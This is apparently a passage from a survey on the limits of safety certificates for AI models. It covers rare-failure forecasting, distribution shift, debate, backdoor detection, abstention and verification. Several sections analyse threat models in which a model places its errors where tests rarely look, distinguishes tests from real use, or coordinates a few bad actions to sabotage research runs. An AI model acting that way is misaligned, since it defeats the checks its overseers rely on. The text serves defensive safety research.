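A certificate based on test data needs no prior over theories of the world, so it avoids the main weakness of the Bayesian harm bounds. But it bounds only the average rate of violations, as the labels define them, on inputs from the tested distribution. A developer who relies on it also has to ask how many violations that rate allows in a large deployment, and on which inputs they will occur.

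### A small rate over many uses

If a model's violation rate is at most one in a million, a billion uses from the tested distribution will produce at most 1,000 violations on average. By July 2025, ChatGPT was receiving over 2.5 billion prompts a day (BGR, *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*), or a billion in less than ten hours.

Certifying that rate takes three million clean tests. Certifying a rate low enough that the expected number of violations in a billion uses is one would take three billion. A 95% chance of no violations in those billion uses requires a rate of about 5 in 100 billion, assuming the uses are independent, and certifying that would take about 58 billion clean tests.

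Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out. They try to forecast rare failures from samples of that size. For each query, they measure the probability p that a response will show the unwanted behaviour. A query with p = 0.001 usually looks safe in a single test, but its p can still be estimated from many responses or from the model's own word probabilities. If a deployment has n queries with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad response is

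1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The queries with the largest p often account for much of this risk. Let Q(n) be the value of p that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n. If −ln Q(n) is 16 at n = 100 and 8 at n = 1,000, it halves with every tenfold increase in n, reaching 4 at 10,000 and 2 at 100,000. Q(n) itself is then one in nine million, one in 3,000, 1.8% and 13.5%. A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably see no failures, but a deployment of 100,000 would probably include a query that fails about one time in seven.

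In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 queries made from a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, forecasts for the worst query were too low 34% of the time. These forecasts are more informative than a certificate from so few queries, since 900 tests without a violation support only a bound of 0.33% on the average violation rate. But the forecasts have no confidence level, because they extend a line fitted to the ten riskiest queries beyond the data.

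A developer may also want to see what the rare failures look like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of a chosen behaviour. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour appears and then trains a copy of the model on the examples found. If the behaviour occurs once in a million responses, the baseline needs about a million samples to find each example.

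### Inputs that become more common

Suppose that after deployment no input is more than c times as likely as it was in testing. The violation rate is the sum, over all inputs, of each input's probability times its chance of causing a violation. No term grows by more than a factor of c, so the total doesn't either. If c = 1,000, a certified bound of 0.0001 on the violation rate in testing becomes a bound of 0.1 after deployment.

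The increase can be that large in practice. If one request in 10,000 uses a trick that always gets past the filter, and the trick spreads until it appears in a tenth of all requests, the violation rate rises from 0.01% to 10%.

For inputs that never occur in the tested distribution, no finite c is large enough. If such inputs make up 2% of requests in deployment, they can add two percentage points to the violation rate, however many tests the model passed. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial release can reduce the mismatch, but not if the requests later change.

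Attackers can do more damage if they choose each input in response to what the filter has done so far. Suppose a threshold filter learns the correct label after each decision. An attacker can send a request with a score between the highest score known to be safe and the lowest known to be unsafe. Whichever label the filter predicts, some threshold is consistent with the opposite label, so the attacker can make the filter wrong every time. This works for real thresholds and for the countable class of rational thresholds. But with 101 possible thresholds, a filter that follows the majority vote of the thresholds not yet ruled out makes at most six mistakes.

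The number of mistakes that an attacker can force in this way is the Littlestone dimension of the class, which is infinite for real thresholds even though their VC dimension is 1. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes a restriction on the attacker under which finite VC dimension is again enough for the average error to approach that of the best hypothesis. The attacker can choose only a distribution for each input, and that distribution can't make any set of inputs more than c times as likely as a uniform distribution would.

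### Violations the labels miss

The true violation rate is at most the labelled rate plus the share of outputs that are violations but have a "safe" label. If that share is 1%, certifying that the labelled rate is below one in a million guarantees only that the true rate is below about 1%, and a larger sample does not help. Showing that the share is below one in a million would take about three million outputs labelled by a more reliable method. A developer who had those labels could use them for the certificate directly.

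The pattern of the mistakes matters too. If labellers miss a random half of all violations, the true rate is twice the labelled rate, so the developer can correct for the misses. But if the specification omits a type of harm, the developer cannot tell from the labelled rate how often that harm occurs.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) faces this problem in a proposal to train AI systems through debate. Two systems argue about an answer, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning side. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to cancel out over training, but not systematic errors, such as those caused by human biases. They also note that asking whether a research paper contains untrue claims can miss papers whose claims are all true but subtly misleading.

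Training can make such gaps matter more. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how systems trained on an imperfect measure of success can score well without doing what the developer wanted. If the labels wrongly accept a type of output, training rewards it, so it may become more common.

### Errors that a model could place

Learning theory usually treats the errors that a certificate permits as scattered at random over the distribution. *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, a 2025 post about the institute's research plans, warns that the worst case for safety is a model advanced enough to control where its errors fall.

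The certificate would still be true, since it limits the average violation rate regardless of what causes the violations. But, as with a judge's miss rate, the limit on the violation rate within a rare situation is the average limit divided by that situation's share of all inputs. If the average limit is one in a million, the model could violate the specification a tenth of the time in a situation that arises once in 100,000 uses, and every time in a situation that arises less than once in a million uses.

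Such a model could pass the tests without recognising them as tests. If it violated the specification only in a situation that arises once in ten million uses, it would probably pass three million tests, but it would produce about 100 violations in a billion uses. If the model can distinguish tests from real use, the test inputs no longer come from the deployment distribution, and the certificate does not apply.

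### When single errors are tolerable

The danger from badly placed errors depends on how much harm one error can do. Christiano (2021), in *Low Stakes Alignment*, calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. In such a setting, the developer can keep collecting data and retraining the model on the decisions it actually faces. If the inputs change, the model may perform badly for a while, but it adapts before the losses become serious.

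Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions between retraining steps, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is a total loss, compared with an aligned model, of at most a constant times

ρk√T.

The average loss per decision then shrinks as T grows. But if the constant and k are both 1, the bound allows a total loss over a million decisions equal to 1,000 of the worst possible decisions. That may be acceptable for a customer-service system, but the bound is useless if one decision can cause a catastrophe.

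This bound has been proven for the standard training algorithm only when the loss is convex, and the loss of a neural network is not. Christiano argues, without proof, that a similar bound should hold for networks if training can easily find the aligned model. Buhl and colleagues add a term ρε′T for a model that still makes errors at a rate ε′ after training. That term grows in proportion to T, so retraining does not reduce its contribution per decision.

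Christiano also warns that a low-stakes setting can be dangerous if the objective is wrong. The situation may get worse through thousands of small changes that humans cannot understand, though no single decision looks serious.

UK AISI acknowledges that retraining is not enough in high-stakes settings, because single errors can still occur. One proposal is to combine many outputs so that nobody acts on a single response. If five responses are each wrong 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong about once in 100,000 cases. But if a model always errs on a particular request, all five responses to that request will be wrong.

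### Abstention and asking for help

A model could also decline to act when it is unsure. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee for models that can abstain, for classes of bounded VC dimension. Their algorithm receives labelled training examples and all the unlabelled test inputs, which an attacker may have chosen with full knowledge of the system. It keeps the error rate on the test inputs low by abstaining on some of them.

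The guarantee on abstentions applies only to the training distribution. If all the test inputs are unlike the training examples, the algorithm may abstain on every one. This is safe when someone else can handle the rejected requests, but an attacker could use it to disable the system.

Deployed systems usually have to answer each input as it arrives. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions (2026)* extends abstention to this case for any class of finite VC dimension d, if the attacker's choices do not depend on the learner's earlier responses. The number of wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions over T inputs grows roughly as d²T^(3/4). For d = 1 and T = 100 million, that is one million, or 1% of inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. For attackers who react to earlier responses, such as users who rephrase a request after each refusal, the paper has results only for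 some classes.

Even a small average error rate is too high if a single error is irreversible, because the risk accumulates over many decisions, as in the exploding bandit experiment. Plaut and colleagues therefore measure performance by the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. They also let the agent ask a mentor what to do.

They first prove that, in general, an agent that asks for help rarely enough to become self-sufficient is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even with a perfect mentor. The outcome is much better if the mentor's possible policies form a class of finite Littlestone dimension, or one of finite VC dimension with the limit on input probabilities described above. The agent's total extra risk over all steps, compared with the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks for help then both approach zero as the number of steps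 grows.

Unlike the pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter, this agent needs no prior weight on the true world model, and the class of policies may be uncountable. But the proof assumes that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations. Formally, the difference in the chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most a constant L times the distance between the situations. This assumption only has to hold for at least one way of measuring similarity, which the agent does not have to know. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help (2025)* extends the approach to environments where the agent's actions permanently change what it faces later. In these environments, the number of requests for help and the total loss of reward both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

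These results address errors on unfamiliar inputs well, but address a model's deliberate errors less well. The theorems apply to an algorithm that asks for help whenever its rule requires it, whereas a trained network that could choose where to err could also choose not to ask.

### Limiting what an error can do

Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is the worst one available, rather than relying on the model's cooperation, and try to arrange the deployment so that a few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. In their example, an AI agent does research in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns a paper. The developer then resets the datacentre. A separately trained checker examines the paper in several debates, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes them all.

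Let Z be the smallest number of bad actions that could sabotage the research. Buhl and colleagues argue that a low enough error rate makes Z bad actions in one run unlikely. How low it has to be depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is one in 10,000 and Z is 10. A run then has one error on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million.

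An agent that controls when it makes errors could make no errors in nine runs out of ten and ten errors in the other. Its average error rate would be the same as if it made one error in every run, but the chance of sabotage in a given run would be 10%, the highest that the average allows by Markov's inequality. To reduce that chance to one in a million without assuming that errors are independent, the developer would need an error rate of one in a billion.

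Resetting the datacentre stops errors from accumulating across runs, but an agent can still coordinate its actions within a run. Raising Z helps only proportionally. Buhl and colleagues recognise that an agent might also coordinate across runs, because they use the same underlying system, and that a more capable agent may need fewer bad actions to cause the same harm. They conclude that current techniques do not make the overall argument strong. Of the proposed replies, limiting harm depends least on the model's behaviour, but developers can use it only where they control what the model's outputs can affect.

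### Agarwal's impossibility argument

A better test may not remove these problems altogether. Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no procedure for certifying alignment over an unbounded set of inputs can be all three of sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it certifies every aligned one), and tractable (its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model).

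Checking whether a ReLU network follows an output rule on every input is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, no algorithm can decide such properties in every case. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have limited input length and numerical precision, so the first result applies to them and the second does not.

The other part concerns evidence. A tractable procedure can examine only finitely many inputs, and two systems may agree on all of those and differ elsewhere. Agarwal illustrates this with systems that take a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if it is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. An aligned system with a threshold of 0.04 and a misaligned one with a threshold of 0.06 differ only on inputs between those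 values, so queries elsewhere cannot tell them apart.

However, the boundary of 0.05 is known, and a single query there separates the two systems, because the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Certifying a system exactly when it outputs 1 at 0.05 gives the right verdict for every threshold except 0.05 itself. Under Agarwal's lower bound, n queries leave a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide uncertified. That bound rules out the single-query test by placing the boundary after the queries, but a developer normally fixes the specification before testing.

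The general proof has a related gap. It assumes that for any finite set of queries, two systems exist that agree on all of them but have different alignment scores. It then treats one system as aligned and the other as misaligned, which does not follow. Systems with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.02 agree at 0.05 and have different scores, but both are aligned. The conclusion does hold for richer classes, such as the filters that can memorise any finite list of scores, if the queries are fixed in advance.

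Random sampling works even for those classes when alignment means a low violation rate. In the threshold example, 10,000 random inputs would reveal about 400 violations by the first system and 600 by the second. A cut-off of 500 would tell them apart with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, without any knowledge of where the violations lie. Agarwal accepts that statistical testing is possible if a small chance of certifying a misaligned system is tolerable, but objects that developers can measure alignment only through imperfect substitutes. This objection raises the specification problem again and does not show a limit on sampling.

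Sampling does not achieve all three conditions exactly. A system just inside the boundary is nearly indistinguishable from one just outside it, so a test that rarely certifies the system outside will usually reject the one inside. The developer also has to choose a distribution over prompts. If the list of possible prompts is infinite, their probabilities cannot all be equal, just as prior weights cannot, and finitely many prompts must have almost all the probability. If the specification allows no violation on any input, a model with one rare failure will usually pass the test anyway, and Agarwal's conclusion about finite testing is correct.

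### Detecting a hidden change at one input

A defender who cannot find every bad input before deployment might still recognise one when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). An attacker chooses a distribution and an original function from a known class. An input, called the trigger, is then drawn at random from the distribution. The attacker replaces the original with another function from the class that disagrees with it on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of inputs overall.

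The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to tell which. With unlimited computing power, the lowest achievable probability of failure is proportional to dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class. This probability is capped at one-half, which the defender can achieve by guessing. Reliable detection is therefore possible exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

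The defender predicts the answer at the given input from the function's answers on a small random sample. It repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote and raises an alarm if the result differs from the function's actual answer. Each sample must be much larger than d to give good predictions, but much smaller than 1/ε to avoid the other altered inputs, so the method requires d to be much smaller than 1/ε.

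Shattering explains why the method cannot do much better. If inputs are drawn uniformly from d points that the class shatters, and the original function labels those points at random, changing one label produces another random labelling. The altered function differs from the original on a fraction 1/d of inputs, but nothing in it shows that it was altered.

For a class of VC dimension 1,000 and a change that affects one input in a million, dε is 0.001, so, ignoring constant factors, detection is highly reliable. A neural network with a billion weights can have a VC dimension above a billion. The theorem then guarantees reliable detection only for changes that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

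The trigger must also be random. For example, the class of filters that each block exactly one request has VC dimension 1. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could start with the filter that blocks it and switch to one that blocks some other random request. The defender would see a filter that blocks one random request and an input that it passes, exactly as in the case with no change. Triggers that a model develops during training may not be random, so the theorem does not settle the institute's concern about strategic errors. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some classes also have no efficient detector, which further limits defenders with realistic computing power.

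### Proof for every input in a region

Formal verification proves that a model obeys a rule on every input in a stated region, which rules out even rare violations there. The proof needs no sample, distribution or hypothesis class, and it still holds if the frequency of different inputs changes, as long as they stay inside the region.

Exact solvers can decide whether a network obeys a simple output rule on a bounded region, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially. Faster methods calculate a range that must contain the network's output. Interval bound propagation, for example, starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the output range satisfies the rule, so does the network, but the range can be too wide. For example, if x lies between 0.5 and 1 and two units both equal x, their difference is always 0, but the method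 treats the units as if they could vary separately and gives a range from −0.5 to 0.5.

Agarwal tested this method on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The method certified regions covering up to 49% of that square and was inconclusive for regions covering 64% or more. For the whole square, it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the impossibility argument, but the method does not rely on finitely many queries. The ranges may be too loose, or the network's output may fall below 0.5 somewhere in the square. An exact solver could distinguish these explanations for a network this small.

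Language models are much harder to verify. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens, so a proof would have to cover enormous sets of prompts at once. It would also need a mathematical definition of a harmful response. A developer could use a second network as the definition, but any mistakes in that network would then be part of the definition. Agarwal thinks exact verification is practical for moderate-sized components such as embedded controllers and classifiers with bounded inputs. *UK AISI's Alignment Team* thinks full formal verification of advanced AI systems as a whole may be too hard, and plans to combine theoretical guarantees with evidence from models' behaviour and internal workings.
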